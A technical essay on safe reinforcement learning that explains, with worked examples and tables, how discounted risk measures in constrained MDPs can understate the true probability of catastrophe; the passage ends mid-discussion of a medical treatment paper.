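# Discounted Risk and the Probability of Catastrophe in Sequential Decisions

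## Two meanings of risk, and what a discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions over many steps. Its designers often want it to earn a high numerical reward while keeping the risk of catastrophe below a stated limit. Many algorithms compute that risk as a sum in which later failures count for less than earlier ones. This discounted risk looks like a probability, but it can be far lower than the probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

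The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each step, the process is in some state. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state.

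### A machine that can wreck itself

For example, suppose a machine is either working or wrecked. At each step, the agent runs the working machine at full or reduced speed. Full speed earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the machine before the next step. Reduced speed earns 0.9 per step and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrecking it. A wrecked machine earns nothing and stays wrecked. "Always run at full speed" and "always run at reduced speed" are both stationary policies.

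The wrecked state is an error state, meaning that it counts as a catastrophe and ends the process. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) base their whole account of risk on such states in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their examples include a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold, and a tank whose level must stay within a permitted range.

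The hazard, written h, is the probability of failing at the next step, given survival so far. Under either of the two policies it is constant. The first-failure time τ is the step at which the process first enters an error state, and it is infinite if that never happens. To get through H steps, the machine has to survive H separate chances of failure, each with probability 1 − h, so its failure probability within H steps is

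$$P(\tau \le H) = 1-(1-h)^H.$$

At full speed this comes to 9.5% over 100 steps and 63.2% over 1,000. Over an unlimited time it is 100% for any constant hazard above zero. The probability of ever failing is therefore a poor measure of risk for a machine that never stops, because it is the same at both speeds even though one is ten times as dangerous per step. It becomes informative when the process can also end well. Geibel and Wysotzki allow for harmless terminal states, such as a goal the agent reaches, and the probability can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

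Reward needs a total too. The return is the sum of all rewards along a run, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t.$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for 0.7%. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99, but 37% of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for the number of steps needed to keep the truncation error below a chosen size. For rewards of at most 1 per step and an error of at most 1 unit out of a possible 100, it comes to 459 steps.

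For the machine, the expected return is the reward per step divided by 1 − γ(1−h). The two policies then compare as follows.

| | Full speed | Reduced speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hazard h | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Failure probability within 100 steps | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Failure probability within 1,000 steps | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| Failure probability ever | 100% | 100% |
| Expected return with γ = 0.99 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
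| Expected total reward without discounting | 1,000 | 9,000 |

An agent that maximises the discounted return runs the machine at full speed unless γ exceeds about 0.992. Without discounting, the cautious policy's return is nine times as high, because the machine lasts ten times as long. Dewanto and Gallagher warn more generally that when nothing in the environment fixes γ, results often depend heavily on it, and that it is hard to determine the value above which the ranking of the best policies stops changing.

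### Risk as an event and risk as a spread

So far "danger" has meant the chance of a wreck, but "risk" can mean more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings in wide use. The oldest quantitative one is the probability of an unwanted event. Another is the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. An American study of reactor safety introduced this usage to risk analysis in 1975, and it has since become standard in many disciplines.

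*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) found that many reinforcement learning researchers treat risk as a property of the return, either its variance or how bad its worst outcomes are. The survey repeats an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. The first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never falls below its average. An agent that ranks policies by average return picks the first, and one that ranks them by worst outcome picks the second. The example concerns how widely the return may vary and needs no error state.

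Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy as the probability that it leads into an error state. This probability can be high or low regardless of how much the return varies. A machine that always wrecks itself at exactly step 50 has a failure probability of 1, but its return has no variance. If a machine cannot break but its reward depends on a coin toss, the variance is large and the failure probability is 0. Limiting the variance therefore does not limit the probability of catastrophe. In a small simulated grid, Geibel and Wysotzki found that heading for the error states as fast as possible produced no more variance than heading for the goals as fast as possible.

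One could try to merge the two meanings by attaching a large negative reward to the error state. Geibel and Wysotzki object on two grounds. First, the return in the chemical plant stands for yield, and it seems wrong to count an explosion that may kill people as lost yield. The second objection is practical, since a penalty of 1,000 or 10,000 will change the policy, but the designer cannot tell from either figure what the probability of failure will be.

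Discounting raises a different problem for each meaning of risk. When risk means the spread of returns, γ is applied before the spread is measured, so a late loss has already shrunk by the time a risk-averse objective is applied to it. When risk means an event, such as a machine wrecking itself at step 300, there is no amount to shrink, but including γ may leave a number that is no longer the event's probability. The literature is not always careful about this. Geibel and Wysotzki write risk as an expected sum of costs with a discount factor of exactly 1. García and Fernández restate that definition with a general γ inside the sum but still call the result a probability, which is correct only if γ equals 1.

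### Do the reasons for discounting reward carry over?

Economists discount because people prefer good things sooner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the exponential form to Tjalling Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from the assumptions that preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates, and that people prefer an earlier reward to an equal later one. In this account, the discount factor γ describes somebody's preferences. In reinforcement learning, γ is often a setting the user tunes, and the values used would be odd as a person's preferences. For example, if a machine makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 halves the value of a reward for about every seven seconds of delay.

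Even a sincere time preference does not turn a discounted risk into a probability. Suppose the machine is certain to wreck itself at step 300. With γ = 0.99, an event at that step has a weight of about 0.05, so someone who really discounts at this rate can consistently pay one-twentieth as much to prevent the wreck as to prevent one now. People can argue over whether it is defensible to care less about a later harm, especially when the harm falls on somebody else. But it is false to report a 5% risk of a wreck, because the chance is 100%. An insurer with a different discount rate could apply it to the true probability and the date, but can't recover either from the 5%, since a machine that has a 5% chance of failing at once and is safe ever after would get the same figure.

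Uncertain termination is a much better argument for discounting. Suppose that after each step the process ends permanently with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the agent does. The expected undiscounted reward up to that point equals the expected discounted return, as Dewanto and Gallagher explain. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) generalizes this by equating the discount function with the probability that the process has not yet terminated. A constant termination rate gives exponential discounting. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), every policy has the same value in an MDP with a given distribution of hazards as in an MDP with the matching discount function.

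This reason does apply to catastrophe, but only if the machine really will be switched off, and at the rate γ implies. Once it is off, it can no longer wreck itself, so failures after that moment should not count. With γ = 0.99, the chance that the machine is still on at step 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, which is far too low for equipment meant to run for years. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions.

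Another problem is that their list of outside causes includes both engine failure and a person shutting down a robot. If engine failure is itself the catastrophe, including it in γ leaves out of the risk figure the event that figure is supposed to count. This doesn't affect expected return, because hazard and discount enter that formula only through the product γ(1−h). The full-speed machine has an expected return of 91.0, the same as an unbreakable machine with a discount factor of 0.98901, even though the full-speed machine is certain to be wrecked eventually.

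The remaining reasons for discounting are mathematical. An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and discounting keeps the sum finite. A failure probability is finite without discounting, since it cannot exceed 1 however long the machine runs. Discounting also guarantees that the standard procedure for computing values converges, because each repetition shrinks the gap between any two candidate answers to at most γ times its previous size. This is as useful for computing a risk as for computing a return, but convergence has no bearing on what the computed number means.

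### Limits on an expected cost

A designer who wants reward and a ceiling on danger can write both into a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward while an expected cost stays below a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the popular version of the limit, which over an episode of H steps reads

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi.$$

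The discounted safety cost of a run, averaged over all the runs the policy may produce, must not exceed the threshold ξ. The cost c lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ_c is the discount factor for cost, which may differ from the one for reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most methods for constrained MDPs work with cumulative cost, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe a threshold on expected cumulative cost as a common approach.

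Cumulative cost constraints are popular because the cost sum has the same form as the return. If both use the same discount factor, reward minus λ times cost can be treated as a single reward. The designer can give that combined reward to an ordinary learning algorithm and adjust λ until the constraint holds, which is the Lagrangian method. A chance constraint, which requires that an undesired event have at most a stated probability, is harder to handle. If it is joint, meaning that it covers all steps together, it cannot be written as a sum of per-step costs unless the state records whether a failure has already happened. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists well-known algorithms that cannot run directly on such constraints and suggests that this may be why researchers normally use cumulative ones.

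An expected cost is not in general a probability, but is closer to the encyclopedia's expectation value, probability times amount. Suppose the machine can overheat and recover, and each step spent overheated has a cost of 1. If it has a 5% chance of overheating once, for 20 steps, the undiscounted expected cost is 1 while the probability of overheating is 0.05. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of steps spent in such states. Limiting the undiscounted expected count therefore guarantees that a joint chance constraint with the same threshold is met, though the limit is sometimes stricter than necessary. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes the cumulative constraint as more lenient than the probabilistic one, which can be true depending on the threshold and on how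 the cost weights each step. Mestres and colleagues show that a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but they stress that the formulations are not equivalent. Their own version discounts the reward but not the probability constraint.

Expected cost and failure probability coincide when a run can incur the cost only once. Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 when the process exits through an error state and 0 otherwise. A run's total cost is therefore 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not, so the expected cost is the failure probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses the same method to rewrite a chance constraint as a constrained MDP. For the full-speed machine over 1,000 steps, the expected cost is 0.632, equal to its failure probability.

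All of this requires a discount factor of 1 on the cost. In the standard form that Wachi and colleagues set out, the discount factor is strictly below 1, although they note that the main ideas extend to the undiscounted case. Geibel and Wysotzki also define a second version of their risk, in which a failure at step τ contributes γ^τ instead of 1. This version is meant to keep the learning algorithm from oscillating.

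## What a discounted risk measures exactly

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, gave the agent two criteria that treat time differently. The agent maximises a discounted return, while its risk, the probability of entering a fatal state, stays undiscounted and must remain below a threshold that the user picks. Geibel and Wysotzki write this risk, for a policy π and a starting state x, as

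$$\rho^{\pi}(x)=P\big(x_i\in\Phi \text{ for some } i \,\big|\, x_0=x\big),$$

where Φ is the set of error states. This is the probability that a run starting in x ever enters one of them. It equals 1 if x is itself an error state and 0 if x is a harmless terminal state.

Because a run can incur their cost of 1 only once, the expected undiscounted sum of costs equals this probability. To charge the cost, Geibel and Wysotzki add an extra state to which the process moves after any terminal state. The cost falls due when the process leaves the error state, one move after it entered. This is a technical detail, but it makes the sum correct for runs that start in an error state, and it fixes the exponent once discounting comes in. A run that enters an error state at step τ pays its cost in move number τ, so the discounted sum for that run is γ^τ. Averaged over runs, this gives the discounted risk:

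$$\rho^{\pi}_{\gamma}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],\qquad \gamma^{\infty}=0.$$

A run that never fails counts as 0. An implementation that records the cost on entry to the failure state uses the exponent τ − 1 instead of τ, which multiplies every discounted risk by 1/γ. This is an increase of about 1% for γ = 0.99 and 11% for γ = 0.9.

Since γ^τ is never more than 1, the discounted risk never exceeds the risk, and it is strictly smaller whenever there is any chance of a first failure after step 0. Both are zero in the same cases, though. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the discounted value of arriving safely in a target region is positive for the same states as the undiscounted probability. The same reasoning applies to failure, because γ^τ is positive for every finite τ. A discounted risk of exactly 0 therefore means that the policy never fails.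 A very small discounted risk doesn't show that failure is unlikely, since with γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail for the first time at step 2,000 has a discounted risk of about 2 in a billion.

### Failure before a random ending

E[γ^τ] is an average of weights, but it can also be read as a probability. Suppose that after each step, starting with step 0, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, independently of the process. The random time T at which it ends is called a geometric horizon. The argument then has three steps.

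1. The episode is still running at step n if it has avoided ending n times in a row, each time with probability γ. Therefore P(T ≥ n) = γ^n.
2. If the process is going to fail at step n, the probability that the episode lasts long enough for this to happen is also γ^n. This is where independence matters, because the date of the failure must carry no information about the date of the ending.
3. Averaging over all possible failure dates gives

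$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P(\tau=n)\,P(T\ge n)=P(\tau\le T).$$

The discounted risk is the probability that failure comes no later than the geometric horizon. This is a different event from the one in Geibel's definition. For the machine that is certain to wreck itself at step 300, the discounted risk of 0.05 is the probability that a machine with a 1% chance of retirement after each step is still in use at step 300.

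Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prove the matching statement for staying safe. Their agent has to adapt to an unfamiliar task, so its state includes its beliefs about which task it faces, but the proof does not depend on that. They begin with the probability of never entering an unsafe state and then define a discounted version of it, which they show to be a probability as well:

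$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(\tau>t)=P(\tau>T).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities of surviving past steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weight on step t is (1−γ)γ^t, which is also the probability that the episode ends at step t. The average is therefore the probability that no failure has occurred by the time the episode ends. The discounted risk is the probability that a failure has occurred by then, so it and the discounted safety value add up to 1.

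The idea appeared before this proof in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), which studies a process that should reach a target before it dies out. The paper introduces an independent random time with the same geometric distribution, and shows that maximising the discounted objective means maximising the probability of reaching the target before both extinction and that random time. It also warns that a small discount factor leaves little time to reach the target, so reaching it may be improbable from some starting points. When the event is a catastrophe, a small discount factor makes the discounted risk low for the same reason, and this low figure is easily mistaken for safety.

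*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* requires a similar weighted average of survival probabilities to be at least 1 − δ and calls δ the tolerated failure probability. That name is accurate only if the horizon is specified, because δ limits the probability of failing before the geometric horizon, apart from a one-step shift in the indexing. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a machine with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,900 per step meets the requirement but has a 41% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

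As γ approaches 1, the random ending moves further into the future, and the probability of failing before it approaches the probability of ever failing. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted safety value converges to the undiscounted one for any fixed policy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves the same limit for the discounted probability of reaching a given state, and extends it to the case where the best policy may change with γ. Li and colleagues' proof uses a step N after which the survival probability hardly changes. The steps before N have a combined weight of at most N(1−γ), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. But N can be very large for a policy whose failures come late, so no single value of γ is close enough to 1 for every policy.

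### Constant hazard

For the machine that can wreck itself, the discounted risk is the outcome of a race. After each step, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ. If it continues, the machine runs for another step and fails with probability h. Failure therefore wins a given round with probability γh, and the race finishes in a given round with probability 1 − γ + γh. The probability that failure wins overall is the first of these divided by the second:

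$$P(\tau\le T)=\frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma+\gamma h}=\frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

| Discount factor γ | Average episode length | Discounted risk at full speed (h = 0.001) | Discounted risk at reduced speed (h = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.09 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The machine is the same in every row. At full speed, it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. Only the probability of the random ending at each step changes. With γ = 0.999, the ending and a failure are about equally likely at each step, so failure comes first about half the time and the discounted risk is about 1/2. With γ = 0.99, the ending is ten times as likely as a failure, so the discounted risk is about 1/11.

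When the hazard h is much smaller than 1 − γ, the discounted risk is approximately h times the average episode length. It is then nearly proportional to the hazard, which makes it useful for comparing policies. At γ = 0.99, the discounted risk is about nine times as high for full speed as for reduced speed, whereas the probability of ever failing is 1 for both.

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* for discounting in systems engineering because, in a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. That is a reason to care about how discounted risk ranks two policies, but not to tell the machine's owner that the chance of a wreck is 9%. The probability of failure over a stated period also distinguishes the two speeds, and the owner can understand it without knowing γ.

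### Violations that do not end the process

Many safety limits concern events that the process can recover from. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) consider buildings on a shared power network in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each building has a controller that reduces its energy costs, and without coordination the controllers can push the network's voltage out of range. The voltage can return to normal, so a run may contain no violations, one or hundreds.

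Suppose that each step in violation costs 1. A violation at step t then adds γ^t to the discounted sum, and γ^t is the probability that the episode is still running at that step. The expected sum is therefore the expected number of steps in violation up to the geometric horizon T. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for costs of any size, the expected discounted cost is the expected cost accumulated by T. If a run can incur a cost of 1 at most once, this reduces to P(τ ≤ T), the probability that the cost occurs by the horizon. Otherwise it is an expected amount and can exceed 1.

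Some algorithms multiply the sum by 1 − γ, so the weight on step t becomes (1−γ)γ^t, the probability that the episode ends exactly at t. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) mistakenly uses this weight in a remark about random horizons where the argument calls for γ^t. The mistake only rescales the objective there. In a safety limit, however, the original sum is the expected number of violations during the episode, while the rescaled sum is the probability of a violation at its final step.

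The rescaled weights define the discounted occupation measure. If p_t(x) is the probability of being in state x at step t, the measure gives that state the value

$$\mu_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}p_t(x).$$

This is the probability of finding the process in state x when the random ending arrives. It is also the share of time that the process spends in x, with early steps weighted more heavily. If every run starts in the same state and never returns to it, that state has a measure of 0.01 with γ = 0.99. Tabas and colleagues show that the measure sums to 1 over all states (in their continuous setting, it is a density that integrates to 1). The measure approaches the distribution of starting states as γ approaches 0, and the long-run distribution, if the process has one, as γ approaches 1.

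Tabas and colleagues use the measure to find out what a common training method enforces. The method adds a penalty to the reward in proportion to a constraint function, which is positive when the voltage is out of range and negative when it is safely inside. This limits only a weighted average of the function, so a comfortable margin at one time can cancel a violation at another. They propose to penalise the mere fact of a violation instead, which leads to the constraint

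$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(\text{violation at step }t)\le\delta.$$

A near-term or discounted chance constraint limits the weighted share of time in violation to δ. This is an improvement because the margin by which a policy stays within the limit can no longer offset violations. But the constraint limits the probability of being in violation at one random moment, so a policy can satisfy it while violating the limit at some point in every run.

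The following table works this out for four patterns of violation with γ = 0.99.

| Pattern | Probability of any violation | Probability of a violation by time T | Expected steps in violation up to T | Weighted share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run violates once, at step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Every run violates once, at step 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Every run violates from step 0 to step 19 | 1 | 1 | 18.2 | 0.18 |
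| One run in 20 violates at every step, the rest never | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |

A policy that is certain to violate the limit at step 0 scores 0.01 in the last column. That policy satisfies a discounted chance constraint with δ = 0.02, but the policy that leaves 19 out of 20 runs free of violations does not. Tabas and colleagues use δ = 0.1 in their simulations. With γ = 0.99, this constraint would allow every run to spend its first ten steps in violation. That may be reasonable for a voltage limit, if the damage builds up with the time spent outside the range. It is a poor way to limit collisions, because a single violation can do all the harm.

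Paternain and colleagues want a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever leaving the safe set. They can't optimise that directly, so they constrain a discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step. They describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient, and recover a joint guarantee up to a chosen step by tightening the limit. For a 95% chance of no violation through step 100 with γ = 0.99, the weighted share of time in violation has to stay below about 0.0002.

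The weighted share equals the discounted risk when failure is permanent, as when a wrecked machine stays wrecked and every later step counts as a violation. Being in violation at time T is then the same event as having failed by time T. For violations that the process survives, a designer can get the same effect by adding a marker to the state that switches on at the first violation and stays on. The discounted chance constraint on that marker limits P(τ ≤ T), and the policy that violates at step 0 scores 1 instead of 0.01.

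Milosevic and colleagues instead treat each violation as if it could end the run, with a probability that depends on its size. After a violation of cost c, the run continues with probability e^(−λc), where the designer chooses λ. With λ = 0.1 and a cost of 1 per step, a run that has spent 20 steps in violation has survived with probability 0.14. When λ is large, a single violation almost certainly ends the run, so the probability of not surviving until T approaches the discounted risk. When λ is very small, that probability is nearly proportional to the expected discounted cost. At a fixed λ, however, the survival probability does not limit the total cost in general, and they construct a two-state example in which the cost grows without bound while the survival probability stays the same.

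The method suits their main application, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where excessive joint torque indicates a worsening gait but the simulation can continue. They describe the constraint as an average of survival over the random horizon "rather than hard pointwise safety", and distinguish the modelled ending from a physical failure of the system.

### When is a random ending a fair model?

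The assumption that runs end at random is easiest to defend when somebody could measure how often they end. Dewanto and Gallagher treat γ as part of the environment's specification when the environment determines the discounting, for example by ending runs at random. Suppose a delivery company withdraws one drone in 1,000 after each day of service, for commercial reasons unrelated to the drone's condition. The company can estimate γ = 0.999 from its records. If a drone cannot crash after it leaves service, the discounted risk is the probability that it ever crashes.

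Retiring the drone on a fixed date changes the chance of a crash, even when the average length of service is the same. If the drone has a daily hazard of 0.001 and the company retires it after exactly 1,000 days, the chance of a crash in service is 63%. With random retirement after 1,000 days on average, it is 50%. Nearly two thirds of the random service lives are shorter than the average, and the few very long ones add too little risk to offset them, because a drone can crash only once.

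The independence assumption can also be false. A careful operator retires machines that show signs of wear, so machines tend to leave service shortly before they would have failed. The true chance of failure in service is then lower than the discounted formula gives for the same average retirement rate. The true chance can be higher than the formula gives if the operator keeps the hardest-worked machines in service longest.

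A discounted risk can still be an exact probability when the chance of ending depends on the state, provided that the model includes that dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) computes the safety of an option, which is a small policy that runs until its own termination rule returns control. The probability of continuing, which may differ from state to state, replaces the discount factor in the calculation. Since the option actually ends, the result is the true probability that it finishes without a failure.

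An option's discounted risk covers only the time until it hands over, so the risk of the whole mission can be much higher. Suppose that an option takes at least one step, continues after each step with probability 0.95 and has a hazard of 0.001 per step. Its chance of failing before it hands over is about 2%. A robot that runs 50 such options in a row, which takes about 1,000 steps, has a 63% chance of failing at some point. Risk accumulates in the same way over successive episodes that use the same equipment.

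Other applications have no such ending. A chemical plant does not have a 1% chance of closing after every control step, and if an engineer picked γ = 0.99 because it made learning stable, nothing in the plant corresponds to the horizon T. Tabas and colleagues acknowledge that a random stopping time may not make sense in every application. The identity still holds mathematically, but it gives the probability of an event that will never take place.

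A real ending may also come before the harm does. Suppose a controller's first action starts corrosion in a pipe that is certain to burst 500 steps later, whether or not the controller is still running, and the controller has a 1% chance of retirement after each step. The probability of the catastrophe is 1, but the discounted risk of the action is only 0.0066, because the controller is usually retired long before the pipe bursts. To count the burst fully, the calculation has to keep modeling the pipe after the controller retires, and must not weight the burst by the chance that the controller is still running.

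## How far discounting understates risks spread over time

Suppose a robot stands on a slope that may give way. Under policy A, it walks off at once, with a 5% chance of a fatal fall at step 1 and no risk after that. Under policy B, it stands still for 300 steps until a crew lifts it off, and the slope gives way with a hazard of 0.1% per step. The failure probability is 5% for A and 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, for B. But with γ = 0.95, the discounted risk is 0.048 for A and only 0.019 for B.

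A designer who limits the discounted risk to 0.02 therefore rules out A and accepts B, which is five times as likely to destroy the robot. No other limit on discounted risk would allow only A, because limits between 0.019 and 0.047 allow only B, higher ones allow both, and lower ones allow neither. A 10% limit on the undiscounted probability, the kind of risk that Geibel and Wysotzki constrain, would allow only A.

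The order reverses because discounting shrinks the two risks by very different amounts. For any policy that can fail,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]=P(\tau<\infty)\times\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\,\big|\,\tau<\infty\big].$$

The discounted risk is the failure probability times the average weight of a failure. This weight is 0.95 for A and 0.07 for B. Two thirds of B's failures come after step 90, but they add only about 0.0002 to its discounted risk. Policies often differ in when they fail as well as how often, so their average weights can differ too. If the average weight were the same for every policy, discounting would only change the scale, and the designer could adjust the limit to match.

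| Discount factor γ | Discounted risk of A (walk off now) | Discounted risk of B (wait 300 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.226 |
| 1 (failure probability) | 0.050 | 0.259 |

The order changes at about γ = 0.981. At γ = 0.99 the order is correct, but B's discounted risk is still only a third of its failure probability.

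### Postponing a certain failure

A policy can also lower its discounted risk by delaying a catastrophe without making it less likely. With γ = 0.99, delaying an inevitable catastrophe from step 1 to step 100 cuts the discounted risk from 0.99 to 0.37, but the failure probability stays at 1.

An agent can lower its discounted risk by delaying a failure instead of making it less likely. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps lowers the discounted risk as much as halving the probability of failure. An agent that minimises discounted risk would choose certain destruction at step 100 (a discounted risk of 0.37) over a 50% chance of destruction at step 1 (0.495).

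The usual defence of discounting is that delay leaves time for repair or new information. This fits the case De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar make for discounting late bugs. Suppose engineers have a 1% chance at each step of finding and permanently fixing the fault, independently of everything else. Repair then works like the random ending of an episode, and a failure that would otherwise occur at step 100 has a true probability of 0.37, equal to its discounted risk with a discount factor of 0.99.

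The defence works only if the fault can be found and fixed. If a crack gives no sign before the part breaks, a delay of 100 steps doesn't help, because nobody knows there is anything to repair. A fault can also become irreparable long before it does any harm, in which case only the delay before that point is useful.

The timing of repairs also matters. Suppose an inspector visits only at step 100 and catches the fault 90% of the time. A failure due at step 99 is certain to happen, while one due at step 101 has a probability of 10%. The discounted risk is 0.37 for the first, which is too low by a factor of almost 3, and 0.36 for the second, which is too high by a factor of more than 3.

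If designers can estimate the chance of repair, they can include it in the model. The failure probability then falls only for policies that leave time for repair. Discounting as well would count the repairs twice. In the example with a 1% chance of repair per step, including repair already lowers the failure probability to 0.37, and discounting would lower it again to 0.13.

### A bound for a stated number of steps

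A discounted risk does limit the probability of failure within a stated number of steps H. Every run that fails by step H contributes at least γ^H to the average, and no other run contributes less than zero. The discounted risk is therefore at least γ^H times the probability of failing by step H, and dividing by γ^H gives

$$P(\tau\le H)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}{\gamma^{H}}.$$

The probability of failing within H steps is at most the discounted risk divided by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.7 times the discounted risk for H = 100 and about 23,000 times for H = 1,000. If the discounted risk is 0.02, the chance of failing within 100 steps is at most 5.5%. For H = 390 or more, the bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

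No smaller factor would work for every policy, since the two sides are equal when all failures come exactly at step H. The bound can be loose for other policies. The machine from the earlier sections, run at full speed, has a discounted risk of 0.09, so the bound allows up to a 25% chance of failure within 100 steps, while the actual chance is 9.5%.

To guarantee at most a 5% chance of failure within 1,000 steps, the designer would have to hold the discounted risk below about 0.000002. This would rule out many policies that meet the 5% target. For example, a policy with a 4% chance of failing at step 1 and no chance of failing later has a discounted risk of 0.04. Raising γ is the better option. The factor 1/γ^H is roughly e^(H(1−γ)), so it is about 2.7 when the effective horizon equals H and about 1.1 when the effective horizon is ten times as long, which for H = 1,000 means γ = 0.9999.

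### When is a discounted limit conservative?

One recent result seems to do without the correction factor. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a sepsis treatment policy from hospital records. Predictions are unreliable for combinations of patient state and treatment that the records do not cover, so a classifier called a guardian assigns those combinations a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0. They want the probability of any violation (a cost of 1) through step H to be less than β, but find this joint chance constraint intractable in most frameworks. They instead require the expected discounted number of violations over unlimited time to be at most β.

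Their lemma states that for any β there are a minimum γ and a maximum H for which the discounted limit is a conservative approximation, meaning that any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint. The proof has two parts:

1. For every policy, the probability of at least one violation by step H is at most the expected number by then, the inequality that Wachi and colleagues note.
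2. The discounted count over unlimited time has to be at least as large as the undiscounted count up to H. Discounting reduces the count for the first H steps, but the violations after step H add to it. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the reduction and the larger the addition, so for a given policy there is a value of γ above which the addition wins.

The second part needs violations to keep accruing after step H. If a policy has the same chance of a violation at every step forever, the discounted limit is conservative for H up to the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. But if the process ends at the first violation and all violations come by step H, nothing accrues after H, and the inequality fails for every γ below 1 unless all violations happen at step 0. For example, a policy with an 11.9% chance of a violation at step 18 and no chance at any other step has a discounted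 count of 0.099 at γ = 0.99, so it satisfies a limit of 0.1 but breaks the chance constraint.

To find one γ that works for all policies, the lemma's proof takes the highest value that any policy needs and assumes that the policy parameters form a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded range). This highest value stays below 1 only if the violations after step H do not shrink to nothing for any policy in the range. The argument is also about a model learned from the records. To extend it from this model to real patients, Yan, Shen and colleagues rely on a short H and a γ close to 1, and they call their argument "heuristic".

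The bound with γ^H holds whatever happens after step H. It also holds for repeated violations, because the discounted count is never smaller than the weight of the first violation. The hospital data come in four-hour intervals and cover up to 72 hours, or about 18 steps. Discounting makes little difference over so short a treatment, even in the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and H = 18, dividing by γ^H raises the limit by only 20%, so a discounted limit of 0.083 would guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.1.

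A longer guarantee is much more expensive, and another result in the same paper may call for one. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by a sum of two terms, one of which covers events after step H:

$$\varepsilon_H=\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{the largest reward or cost per step}.$$

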